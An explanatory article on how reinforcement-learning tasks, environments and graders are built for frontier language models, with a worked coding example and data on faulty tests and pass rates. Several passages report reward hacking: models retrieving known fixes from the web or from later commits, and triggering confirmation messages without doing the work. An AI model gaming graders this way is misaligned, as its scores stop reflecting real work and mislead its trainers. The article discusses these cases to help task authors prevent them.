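# Creating reinforcement-learning tasks for frontier AI models: the work, the staffing and the evidence

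## What a reinforcement-learning task is and why labs need so many

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by letting it try something, scoring the result, and changing the program so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers used it to build the systems that mastered chess and Go. Since 2024 the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, have applied it on a large scale to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Unlike chess, work such as fixing software or preparing accounts does not come with rules and a winner, so someone has to create tasks for the model. A task consists of a prompt that sets an objective and a grader that decides how far the model met it. Making tasks has become an industry, and many people who work in it think the supply of good ones now limits how fast models improve.

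### The training loop

A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times. Each complete attempt is called a rollout, and the grader gives it a score, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the choices in the better rollouts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. Training then moves on to the next tasks. Because the model learns from scores on its own attempts, nobody has to show it how to do the work.

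Labs publish little about their own training runs, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, describes one in detail. At each step the model received 32 questions and produced 16 answers to each, for a total of 512 rollouts. A program graded mathematics by comparing the final answer with the correct one, and code by running it against prepared tests. Answers in the required format earned a second reward of equal weight. For each answer, the algorithm then subtracted the average reward of the 16 answers to that question and divided the result by their standard deviation. Suppose the grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and four of the sixteen are right. Each right answer then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, within limits that keep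 any one update from changing the model too much. Over the run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### How this differs from other training

Training on tasks comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, much of it from the internet. Pretraining gives the model its ability to use language and most of its knowledge.

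Supervised fine-tuning also follows pretraining, but it works by imitation. Developers collect examples of good answers, or records of successful attempts at a job, and train the model to reproduce them. One good example of a job is enough, whereas reinforcement learning needs several attempts of differing quality. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the trade for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, say this makes fine-tuning more practical where good attempts are easy to produce and a reliable grader is hard to build. The drawback is that the examples limit how good the model can become. DeepSeek's researchers wanted to see what a model would discover without human examples to copy, so they trained R1-Zero, the version described above, without supervised fine-tuning. It reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so they used thousands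 of conversational examples to fine-tune the released model.

Training on human preferences is also reinforcement learning. People, or a model standing in for them, choose the better of two answers. Another model learns to predict those choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. This suits qualities such as helpfulness, which no program can check. It also invites reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing what the task was meant to require, because the model being trained can learn to exploit flaws in the predictor. DeepSeek's team kept such predictors out of its reasoning training for this reason, and in the final stage it used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps. Programs that check answers are harder to exploit, though models do find ways to cheat them.

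### Tasks and environments

Many tasks require the model to act as well as write. The environment consists of what the model acts in and the actions it can take. A mathematics problem may not need an environment, but fixing a bug in a program does. For that, Barber and Denain describe the usual environment as a copy of a code repository, frozen at a point where some of its tests fail, with an operating system and tools for reading and changing the files. The grader runs the tests again after the model has tried to fix the bug. In another of their examples, the model has to turn raw sales data into a pivot table of revenue by region in a copy of Excel. The grader compares the result with a reference solution, a known correct answer that also shows the task is possible.

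Both are verifiable tasks, since a program can check the result. For work with no single right answer, labs use a rubric, a written list of criteria that a judging model applies. Writing a rubric can take expertise. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) reports that OpenAI gathered more than 260 physicians to write rubrics for answers to health questions. OpenAI used these rubrics to evaluate models, but the same kind of grader can supply a reward in training.

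People in the field disagree about where a task ends and an environment begins. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adopts a formal definition in which the reward is part of the environment. The maintainers of OpenEnv, an open-source toolkit, use the word similarly. In *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), whoever writes the environment also defines the task and the feedback. Others use "environment" to mean a single packaged computer system with one task in it, or a whole collection of them. The difference matters when companies quote figures. One copy of an office program may support hundreds of tasks, while a code repository often supports just one, so the number of environments a lab has is a very poor guide to how many tasks it has.

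### From o1 to office work

The present demand for tasks goes back to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Barber and Denain write that OpenAI trained it on mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt at each, against 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. It also reported that performance kept rising as OpenAI used more computing power for reinforcement learning, which gave anyone with more computing power a reason to want more tasks.

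Other labs followed in 2025. In a review of the year quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards the new major stage of training. He wrote that it returned so much capability for the money that it "gobbled up the compute" labs had intended for pretraining. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, attributes 18 months of OpenAI's gains to training done after pretraining, on the grounds that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same pretrained model. This is an outside firm's interpretation, and OpenAI is secretive, but it is consistent with Karpathy's account.

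The tasks also moved closer to paid work. Early coding tasks ended when the tests passed. One founder told Barber and Denain that newer ones give the model a working engineer's tools: GitHub, a tracker for outstanding jobs and a code editor. Another expected rapid growth in "enterprise workflows", such as filing an expense report or updating customer records. Reinforcement learning also grew as a share of training work at Scale AI, a vendor (an outside company that sells tasks, environments or the labour to make them). Its head of product for environments, Chetan Rane, said in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) that it made up more than half of the firm's training work in February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.

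By late 2026 some training tasks lasted for hours. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of up to nine copies of one model on attempts that could run for more than five hours. Vague instructions also made office tasks harder. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the vendor Turing built an environment for scheduling meetings and found that success fell from roughly 90% to roughly 40% when the instructions described a calendar in ordinary words instead of giving its exact identifier. People at work rarely give exact identifiers, so a lab that wants a useful office assistant needs tasks with similarly vague instructions and a grader that can still tell whether the right meeting ended up in the right calendar.

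### Why tasks run out

Labs could draw on the whole internet for pretraining. No comparable stock of reinforcement-learning tasks exists, as Kourabi and Patel point out, so people have to build most of them from scratch.

As training improves a model, some of the tasks it trained on also stop being useful. A task's pass rate is the share of the model's rollouts that succeed. Once it reaches 100%, all sixteen answers in DeepSeek's scheme earn the same reward, so the algorithm has no basis for favoring one over another. The same is true of a task the model never solves. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91 on one existing set of tasks, which left little room for improvement, and 35 after researchers made the set's environments harder. Labs can therefore sometimes renew an old environment instead of replacing it.

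How many tasks labs need also depends on how far a skill carries over from one kind of work to another. Rane told Kantrowitz that some generalisation happens but that it has "fundamental limitations". Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) wrote in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* that abilities trained on narrow tasks deteriorate rapidly outside the contexts of training. Their company, Mechanize, sells tasks, as Scale AI does, and such businesses benefit from poor generalisation because labs then have to buy new tasks for every domain. The labs are more optimistic, according to the essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, and are betting that practice on millions of verifiable tasks, across thousands of environments, will produce general problem-solving ability. Better generalisation would mean that labs didn't have to cover every profession, but they would still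 need a very large and varied collection of tasks.

The same essay explains that tasks are much harder to create in some domains than in others because training needs many attempts from an identical starting point. An engineer can copy a code repository a thousand times, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents going through its checkout. The builder has to make a working imitation of the shop first, which takes a lot of labour. For winning a court case or running a business, no adequate imitation exists, and the result may take months or years to arrive.

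Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that a lab cannot make up for poor tasks with more computing power. They describe tasks and compute as complements, so a lab that spends heavily on one and skimps on the other wastes most of the money. Each task requires dozens of long rollouts, and labs reuse it in several training runs, so they expected the compute for one task to reach about $2,400 over its lifetime. A lab that saves a little on the task puts all of that at risk. The figure depends on guesses about the length of rollouts and the number of reuses, and it comes from a firm that sells carefully made tasks. The reasoning holds up reasonably well without the figure, because if a grader accepts wrong answers, running it more often trains the model more thoroughly to give them.

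### The bottleneck claim

The strong form of the bottleneck claim is that frontier models would improve faster if labs had more good tasks, and that extra compute or better algorithms would achieve much less while the supply of tasks stayed the same. Barber and Denain make a weaker claim, calling the creation of tasks and environments "a key bottleneck", which allows for others. They cite Kevin Lu, who has argued that scaling up environments is one of the key challenges for continued progress. *SPADE* (2026), a research paper on artificially generated environments, goes further and reports a "growing consensus" that the next frontier lies in environments rather than algorithms. It traces the idea to the prominent reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, who it says see generating enough varied environments as the main bottleneck. Vendors such as Mechanize, who have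 the most to gain if people believe the claim, argue along similar lines.

Barber and Denain's interviews are the fullest account of what people in the business think. They consulted 18 people at environment start-ups, frontier labs and "neolabs", a loose term for newer model developers such as Cursor. Nine spoke to them on calls and nine answered by text or email. Four others only checked whether the findings were plausible. Barber and Denain quote their interviewees anonymously and don't say how many held each view, and some interviewees were founders whose income depends on labs needing tasks. Their complaint was also narrower than the headline claim. One founder said that finding experts to write tasks "isn't that hard" and that the trouble is managing them and controlling quality. By this account, labs are short of organised, well-checked work, which more money or more contractors alone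 would not supply.

The claim would be false if labs added good tasks and their models improved no faster. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) found something like this on a small scale. Adding types of environment could make the performance of agents that handle both images and text fluctuate or even decline, which suggests that the mix of environments matters as well as the number. The claim would also be false if compute ran short before tasks did. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay from the AI governance research group Oxford AIGI, argues that a model learns far less per unit of compute in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. If that inefficiency is the real constraint, a lab with unlimited excellent tasks would still make slow, expensive progress.

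Even if the claim is true now, it might not stay true. AI pipelines can generate tasks with little human work, and these tasks would end the shortage if they were good enough. The essay on learning on the job predicts that computer use will advance quickly once models can build faithful copies of applications by themselves. More broadly, it predicts that by the end of 2027 models may improve mainly through the work they do for users, in which case purpose-built tasks would matter much less.

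## Writing one task, step by step

Until models learn mainly from the work they do for users, someone has to build tasks for them in advance. Coding tasks are the easiest kind to explain because a software project already contains most of the parts: code with a fault, a report of the fault, and usually tests that show whether the code works.

Labs keep their training tasks private, so most public knowledge about writing tasks comes from benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to measure models. A benchmark task has the same parts as a training task, but a bad grader does more lasting damage in training than in a benchmark, where it only produces a wrong score.

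### Choosing the skill and the code

The author starts with a job that current models do badly. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work done through a computer's command line, asked contributors for tasks that someone would pay a person to do. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) recommends finding out where a model struggles by running it on a draft task five times and reading the logs to see what the failures have in common. A failure may have little to do with the problem the author set. Bercovich, who reviews tasks for Terminal-Bench, describes GPT-5 failing one because it opened files in nano, a text editor designed for a person at a keyboard, and got stuck.

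Bercovich wants tasks to be difficult because the approach is hard to work out, and he objects to tasks that models fail by putting a dollar sign in a field meant for a plain number. Scale AI, which contributed more tasks to the latest Terminal-Bench than any other organisation, reports a weakness closer to the kind he wants tasks to test. According to *TERMINAL-BENCH 3.0* (Romero Calvo, He and colleagues, 2026), models carry out a plan well but often pick a convenient method that doesn't fit the problem, sometimes after working out the right one and then arguing against it.

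Next, the author needs a software project that calls for the skill. On GitHub, where many projects keep their code, a fix usually arrives as a pull request, a proposed change that other developers review before they accept it. It often includes new tests. The author picks a pull request and sets the project to the commit, or saved version, from just before the fix. The author must also remove later versions so that the model can't look up the answer.

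### Packaging the task

Software can stop working when a library it relies on changes. The author therefore puts the project in a container, a sealed package that holds an operating system and everything else the project needs, and fixes the version of each component. Otherwise, a correct solution can fail because of the software around it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) names the operating system and the version of Python, the programming language, as two things that could disrupt the tests in SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark built from pull requests.

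Harbor's *Task Structure*, the documentation of an open-source toolkit for running tasks, describes the finished package. A task is a folder containing the prompt, instructions for building the container, a script that runs the tests and, ideally, a reference solution. A settings file limits time and memory and determines whether the model can use the internet. The test script ends by writing the reward to a file, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure.

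Harbor keeps the tests in a separate folder and copies them into the container just before they run. The latest versions of Terminal-Bench run the tests in a second container, which receives only the files the model produced. This makes the tests harder to tamper with and lets the maintainers regrade old attempts after they correct a test.

### Writing the prompt

Bercovich complains that most people write task prompts the way they write any other prompt, with hints and repetition to help the model succeed. He prefers to state the desired result once, as if to an experienced engineer, and leave the method open. One of his tasks gave the model a Windows XP installation disk and asked it, in a few short paragraphs, to get Windows running in a virtual machine. The model had to build a new disk with answers to all the installer's questions, then wait 30 to 60 minutes for the installation to finish.

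A short prompt still has to state everything the tests require, except what a competent person would infer, because the model never sees the tests. Bercovich thinks brevity helps with this, since each extra detail could be ambiguous or the tests might not check it. For the same reason, he wants people to write prompts by hand, or at least to edit an AI's draft heavily.

### Writing the tests and the reference solution

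According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), a solution to a SWE-bench task has to pass two kinds of test. FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the original code and pass once someone has fixed the problem. PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the fix, and they catch solutions that break something else.

The author also writes a reference solution and checks that the tests fail on the untouched code and pass on the solution. Bercovich wants the reference solution to find the fault by running commands, as the model would have to. A solution that goes straight to the answer may depend on something that only the author knew.

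### An invented example

The task below is invented. A program reads suppliers' invoices, and its file `dates.py` turns written dates into a form the computer can use:

```python
from datetime import datetime

FORMATS = ("%Y-%m-%d", "%m/%d/%Y", "%d/%m/%Y")

def parse_date(text):
    for fmt in FORMATS:
        try:
            return datetime.strptime(text, fmt).date()
        except ValueError:
            pass
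    raise ValueError(f"Not a date: {text}")
```

The function tries three formats in order: year-month-day, month/day/year and day/month/year. Because it tries month-first before day-first, it reads 04/03/2026 as 3 April, although the supplier meant 4 March. The bug is easy to miss because the function reads 25/03/2026 correctly. There is no month 25, so it moves on to the day-first format.

The prompt:

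> Our suppliers write the day first, but `parse_date` reads 04/03/2026 as 3 April instead of 4 March. A date that only works with the month first, such as 03/25/2026, should raise a `ValueError`. Dates like 2026-03-04 must keep working.

The hidden tests:

```python
import pytest
from datetime import date
from dates import parse_date

# These must change from failing to passing
def test_day_comes_first():
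    assert parse_date("04/03/2026") == date(2026, 3, 4)
    assert parse_date("12/11/2026") == date(2026, 11, 12)

def test_month_first_is_an_error():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        parse_date("03/25/2026")

# These must keep passing
def test_year_first():
    assert parse_date("2026-03-04") == date(2026, 3, 4)

def test_day_above_twelve():
    assert parse_date("25/03/2026") == date(2026, 3, 25)
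```

The first test includes a date that the prompt doesn't mention, so a model can't pass by writing a special case for 04/03/2026.

The reference solution deletes `"%m/%d/%Y"` from `FORMATS`, and all four tests then pass. A tempting wrong solution swaps the last two formats instead. It reads 04/03/2026 correctly but still accepts 03/25/2026, because the function falls back on the month-first format. Only the second test fails on this solution, so without that test, training would reward it.

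Another developer might ignore the list of formats and rewrite the function:

```python
def parse_date(text):
    fmt = "%d/%m/%Y" if "/" in text else "%Y-%m-%d"
    return datetime.strptime(text, fmt).date()
```

This is also correct and passes all four tests. Now suppose the author adds a fifth test, to confirm that the list matches the one in the reference solution:

```python
from dates import FORMATS

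def test_formats():
    assert FORMATS == ("%Y-%m-%d", "%d/%m/%Y")
```

The rewritten function leaves the old list in place, so it fails. The prompt doesn't mention a list of formats, and users wouldn't notice the difference, but in training the model would get no reward for a correct answer.

### How often tests go wrong

Overly narrow tests are common in tasks that come from real projects. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out, developers write the tests in a pull request to confirm one particular change. They have no reason to allow for other solutions. In one SWE-bench task, the bug report described a setting that had no effect. The hidden test required a warning with the exact wording that the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

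OpenAI had 93 software developers screen SWE-bench for faults like this, and published 500 tasks that passed as SWE-bench Verified. It later audited 138 of those tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required specific implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for things that weren't in the prompt. For example, one pull request had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function, and the tests covered all three, but the prompt described only one. The share of flawed tasks across all 500 is probably lower, because the audit covered only tasks that a strong model struggled with.

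*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an estimate for the full set. For each task, two AI models were asked whether every fix would pass if several competent developers each wrote a correct one from the prompt alone. Any author could ask the same question about a draft. The models answered on a four-point scale, where a test that demands one exact error message scores 3 and a test of how the developer wrote the fix, like the fifth one above, scores 4. In SWE-bench Verified, 23% of tasks scored at least 3 from both models, as did 35% of the public tasks in its successor, SWE-bench Pro.

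To check these verdicts, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the suspect tests in SWE-bench Verified and reran 2,186 solutions that had failed them, and 61% now passed. Looser tests also let through more wrong solutions, so for comparison the researchers loosened tests that neither model had flagged, and 29% of the solutions that had failed those tests now passed. The gap suggests that over-narrow tests were rejecting correct solutions, though some of the 61% are presumably wrong.

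An author who finds such a test can loosen it or add the missing requirement to the prompt. Aggarwal and Hu accepted a loosened test only if it still failed on the original code and passed on the reference solution and on the solutions that had succeeded before. One of their repaired tests would still have accepted an incorrect file path, because none of these checks can detect that a test has become too loose.

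Tests can also be too weak from the start. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified, or about 20%. In one task, the original test tried only text passwords, and 25 solutions passed despite mishandling other kinds of input. SWE-bench also ran only the test files that the original pull request had changed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found, by running all of a project's tests, that a further 7.8% of accepted solutions were wrong. That is a good reason to include as many must-keep-passing tests as possible, after removing those that only check style, such as stray spaces at the end of a line.

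Even a test that fails before the fix and passes after it may not detect the bug. *SWE-Factory* (2025) describes a task in which the test program crashed on the original code before running any tests, because the code lacked something that the tests tried to load. All 21 tests passed after the fix, but the crash was no evidence that any of them could detect the bug. A task author therefore has to check why a test failed.

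### A spreadsheet task

Office work rarely comes with a pull request, so the author has to create more of the task. For *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets, experts built a complete workbook with correct formulas, then removed part of it or introduced errors, and wrote an instruction for restoring it. Two other experts solved each task without seeing the answer. Where their results differed from the original, the team revised the task until the solutions agreed. If the task were to turn a company's sales records into a table of revenue by region and quarter, this step would probably reveal that the instruction didn't say whether to subtract refunds, or which date determines the quarter a sale belongs to.

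The author also has to choose the software. *Spreadsheet-RL* (Chi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained a model in Microsoft Excel because free alternatives such as LibreOffice lack many of its newer functions. The grader therefore has to open every finished workbook in Excel, recalculate it and compare the result with the reference, which can be slow and requires Windows. To handle this, the researchers built a separate grading service, so the training process could submit workbooks and check for results later.

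Using a copy of Excel avoids depending on Microsoft's program, but Excel is hard to copy. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has AI agents build an Excel-style program, and the requirements include about 75 functions, pivot tables, and importing and exporting Excel files without losing formulas or formatting. Excel itself has several hundred functions. If a model used a function missing from the copy, its solution would fail there even though it works in Excel, and the model might learn to avoid that function.

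Task authors usually have to use copies of websites because live sites change. *RL Environments are Worthless*, by the task vendor Chakra Labs, gives the example of DoorDash, a food-delivery service whose shops and menus change all the time. An answer that was right when the author wrote the task may be wrong a month later. For *Mage-VL-Cowork*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft copied the layout, styling and images of real sites and filled their databases mainly with real data from sources such as ESPN and Stack Exchange. The system restores a clean copy of the database before each rollout.

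AI now does much of the copying. In *Fara-1.5* (2026), a coding agent typically needed three to five rounds before its copy behaved as the original site did in recordings of people using it. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) describes an agent that also tests its copy in a browser and fixes what doesn't work. A lab researcher, however, told Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that they let an AI write it without much checking, and that many useless environments exist as a result.

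Some of the worst bugs involve a copy's data. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) argues that an artificial site must be consistent as well as able to run. For example, if the model cancels an order, both the order page and the customer's account should show the cancellation. If only one does, the model may treat the correct action as a mistake and learn to avoid it.

### Clicks, tool calls and what to check

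The model can operate the software by looking at the screen and clicking, as a person would, or by calling programmed tools. Clicking works with almost any program, including business systems that can't be operated any other way. Tool calls are more direct. *MBABench* (2026) describes 19 spreadsheet tools, including ones that read a range of cells, enter a formula and freeze the headings.

The model could also write its own code to edit the workbook, but Chi and colleagues found this fragile for smaller models. Deleting a row, for example, shifts everything below it, and the code has to allow for that. Purpose-made tools and reinforcement learning together raised one small model's success rate on an existing spreadsheet benchmark from 12.0% to 23.4%. An author who wants the model to learn to use Excel's menus would still have to choose clicks, since tool calls bypass the menus.

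Then the author decides what the grader should check. If the question is which region earned the most, the grader only needs to compare the model's answer with the correct one. If the job is to produce the table, the grader has to inspect the workbook. Chi and colleagues compare only the cells that the model was supposed to change, whereas *SpreadsheetBench 2* compares every cell, which also catches damage elsewhere in the file. This scoring is harsh. On the *SpreadsheetBench 2* financial modelling tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 got about 90% of the required cells right but completed only 34% of the tasks without an error.

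When a task uses a website, the grader can inspect the site's database. *Fara-1.5* compares the database before and after the attempt, and a judging model checks that the changes match the task. Checking only the screen is riskier. Chakra Labs warns that if the grader looks for a confirmation message, the model being trained may learn to trigger the message without placing a valid order.

### When no program can check the result

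A program can check the figures in the revenue table, but it can't easily tell whether a finance director would find the workbook clear. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) assesses such qualities, including whether the inputs have sources and whether the headings stay in view on a long sheet. Brown (2026) gives refunds as another example in *Reinforcement Learning Without Verifiable Rewards*. A database can show that a refund went through, but not whether the agent handled the customer well. Brown leads applied research at Prime Intellect, which provides tools for this sort of training.

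The usual answer is a rubric. For the revenue table, it might require the title to give the currency and the summary to mention any region where revenue fell. Brendan Foody, who runs the vendor Mercor, compares it to a professor's marking scheme. In *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, he says that someone writing a rubric for a slide presentation has to think of perhaps ten good ways to make it and dozens of possible mistakes. For Mercor's legal tasks, lawyers from large firms describe a real project they worked on and outline the emails and files that went with it. The model then has to use those documents to work out, for example, a company's maximum liability, and the lawyers' rubric lists what an accurate answer contains.

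A rubric covers only what its author thought of, and a loosely worded criterion can reward poor work. To find these flaws, Mercor scores ten rollouts with a new rubric and has people and AI systems check whether the scores match the quality of the work. Foody, who has an interest in the matter because he sells experts' time, doubts that a model can write a rubric for its own mistakes, because it might get half the criteria right and half wrong. Brown is somewhat more hopeful about AI judges. He says they can often detect cheating that people would find obvious in hindsight, but that detecting it afterwards doesn't guarantee preventing it during training.

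The judging model that applies the rubric can make mistakes, for instance by accepting the other model's account of what it did. To guard against this, *DUET* (2026) instructs a spreadsheet judge to work out what a correct result would contain before it looks at the attempt, and to calculate the expected values itself where it can. The judge must then compare the finished workbook with the original cell by cell, looking for unwanted changes as well as the requested ones.

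How far authors can trust such judges is still uncertain. *SpreadsheetBench 2* graded its charts using a judging model with a rubric for each task. A majority vote of the model's judgments on each criterion agreed with human reviewers 94.5% of the time. That is encouraging, but it comes from one model's answers to 24 chart tasks. A model in training also makes so many attempts that it could learn to exploit a judge that errs even 5.5% of the time. According to Bercovich, Terminal-Bench allows a judging model only in rare cases where the author can show that it almost never makes a mistake, for example because several different models always reach the same verdict.

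Another option is to compare the attempt with work that a professional has already done. This gives the judge a concrete reference, but a good report can look very different from the professional's version, and the judge may penalise the difference. People are better able to allow for such differences. In GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, trained reviewers grade whole pieces of work, though OpenAI calls the approach resource-intensive. Having people grade hundreds of rollouts at every step of training would be too expensive. A more realistic option, which Foody also mentions, is to have people rank a sample of attempts and then check whether the automatic grader agrees with their ranking.

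### Who can write tasks, and how long it takes

Building an environment is mostly engineering, but writing good tasks for it takes other skills. One founder told Barber and Denain that knowledge of the field and expert prompting matter more than skill in machine learning. A researcher at a newer lab added product sense, or knowing how people use these tools. Another thought a very heavy user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, might be better than an AI researcher at judging what models can't yet do.

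The emphasis on prompting can be reconciled with Bercovich's complaint about people who write tasks like prompts if prompting is useful for the experience it gives. Someone who has spent hundreds of hours guiding a model through difficult work knows where it goes wrong, and can write a good task by leaving out the guidance.

There are few figures for the time involved. *SpreadsheetBench 2* took more than 1,500 hours of expert work for 321 tasks, or nearly five hours each. To explain how Mercor works out its costs, Foody used the example of a task that takes ten hours of human time. He also mentioned tasks that take people up to a month, but it isn't clear whether he meant writing them or doing them.

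Some of the work comes after the task is in use. Terminal-Bench 3.0 launched with 74 tasks that had all been through several rounds of review. For the next version, the team removed eight tasks and repaired another 19 whose instructions, environments or tests had proved unreliable or badly specified.

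## Testing a task for difficulty and for cheating

A faulty task can do lasting damage in training, so labs have good reason to test each one first. The model should succeed on a task sometimes but not always, and the grader should reward attempts that do what the prompt asks and no others.

### How training compares attempts

Labs often train with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm in DeepSeek's scheme, or with a close variant. It scores each rollout against the others in its group, meaning the model's rollouts on the same task. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, write this score, called the advantage, as:

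> advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model succeeds on two of eight attempts, with rewards of 1 and 0 as before. The group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. Rarer successes count for more, so a single success in eight would get about +2.65.

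If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the lab has paid for attempts that teach the model nothing. This happens often. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on 512 tasks from SWE-Gym, a public collection of coding tasks built from GitHub. Over three runs, 38% of the groups had identical rewards, even though tasks that the model never solved were limited to 15% of the set.

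### Setting a difficulty target

The chance of a useful group depends on the task's pass rate, p, and the number of rollouts, k. All k rollouts succeed with probability pᵏ and all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so:

> chance of a mixed group = 1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Pass rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 25% | 90% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 70% | 94% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
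| 95% | 34% | 56% | 96% |

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. The model learns nothing from a group of rollouts unless it contains both successes and failures. At a 2% pass rate (top row), a group of eight has only a 15% chance of containing both, while a group of 64 has a 73% chance. At 0.1%, even a group of 64 has only a 6% chance.

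The test is noisy. A task with a true pass rate of 2% has a 27% chance of producing no successes in 64 rollouts, and an 8% chance of producing none in 128. A lab that discards every task with no successes in 64 rollouts will lose some that it could have used.

One interviewee also suggested dropping a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. The formula doesn't fully explain this, because 94% of groups of eight are still mixed at that point. A likelier reason is that the model has little left to learn from the task and its pass rate is still rising. At a 95% pass rate, two-thirds of groups would be wasted, and a harder task would use the computing power better.

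*Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar preference into its training method. Among tasks the model has solved at least once, the method favours those with a recent success rate near 25%. A task with a 70% success rate is about a fifth as likely to be chosen as one at 25%.

The method also reserves 20% of its attempts for tasks the model has never solved, and temporarily sets aside tasks the model keeps failing. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described a similar mix, with success rates of 0% on some tasks, 5% on others and 30% on others. The mix includes tasks at 0% because the model may become able to solve them as training goes on.

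A pass rate applies to only one model, so a lab has to measure it again for each new model. The pass rate also depends on the prompt. In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that if a prompt lists the steps, such as checking the logs, verifying the database and undoing the last update, the rollouts become nearly identical and the model learns little from them. They moved the important details to a simulated user, so the model had to work out what to ask.

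### Telling a hard task from a broken one

A pass rate of zero could mean that a task is hard or that nobody could pass it. One founder told Barber and Denain that you can't rule out the second possibility "unless you've had another annotator do a blind solve". In a blind solve, a second person attempts the task with the same prompt and tools as the model, without seeing the reference solution or the tests. If the grader accepts the result, the task is possible and the model can't do it yet. If the grader rejects work that looks correct, the prompt is probably missing something or the tests are too narrow.

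A successful blind solve is better evidence than the reference solution that a task can be solved from its prompt, because the reference solution's author may have known things the prompt doesn't mention. A blind solve still doesn't prove that the grader would accept every other good solution.

If no rollout solves a task, there is good reason to suspect the task is faulty. Zhang, Xu and colleagues had two AI models look for test conditions in SWE-Gym that might reject a correct fix. AI agents then wrote alternative fixes and ran the tests on them. Of the tasks that a small model never solved in eight attempts, 74% had a test that rejected a correct fix, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. The models that judged the tests didn't know the pass rates. Human labels from an earlier study showed a similar gap, 61% against 21%.

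An AI judged whether alternative fixes were reasonable, but tests with repaired prompts support the result. When the researchers added the missing requirement to the prompt, the model's successes rose by an average of 2.1 out of eight attempts. On one task, adding one sentence raised them from zero to seven.

### False failures and false passes

A false failure is a correct attempt that the grader rejects. One SWE-Gym task asked for a warning about an outdated feature but didn't give the wording, while the hidden test required the original developers' exact sentence. All eight rollouts in one group added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and passed, and four others failed only because of the wording. Under the GRPO rule above, the two would each get +1.73 and the four −0.58, so training would favour recalling a sentence over fixing the problem.

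A false pass is an attempt that the grader accepts although the model hasn't done what the task required. Some are ordinary mistakes that the tests miss, and others are reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality. One gave the example of a model that finds the fix in a project's later commits. The code may be good, but the model has practised looking up an answer instead of working one out.

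In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how often models looked up the fix for a coding task, in a study for the coding-tool company Cursor. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the fix. Most found it on the public web, and others in the project's history. When both sources were blocked, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus lost far less than 63% of its successes, which suggests that it could have solved many of the tasks it had looked up without doing so.

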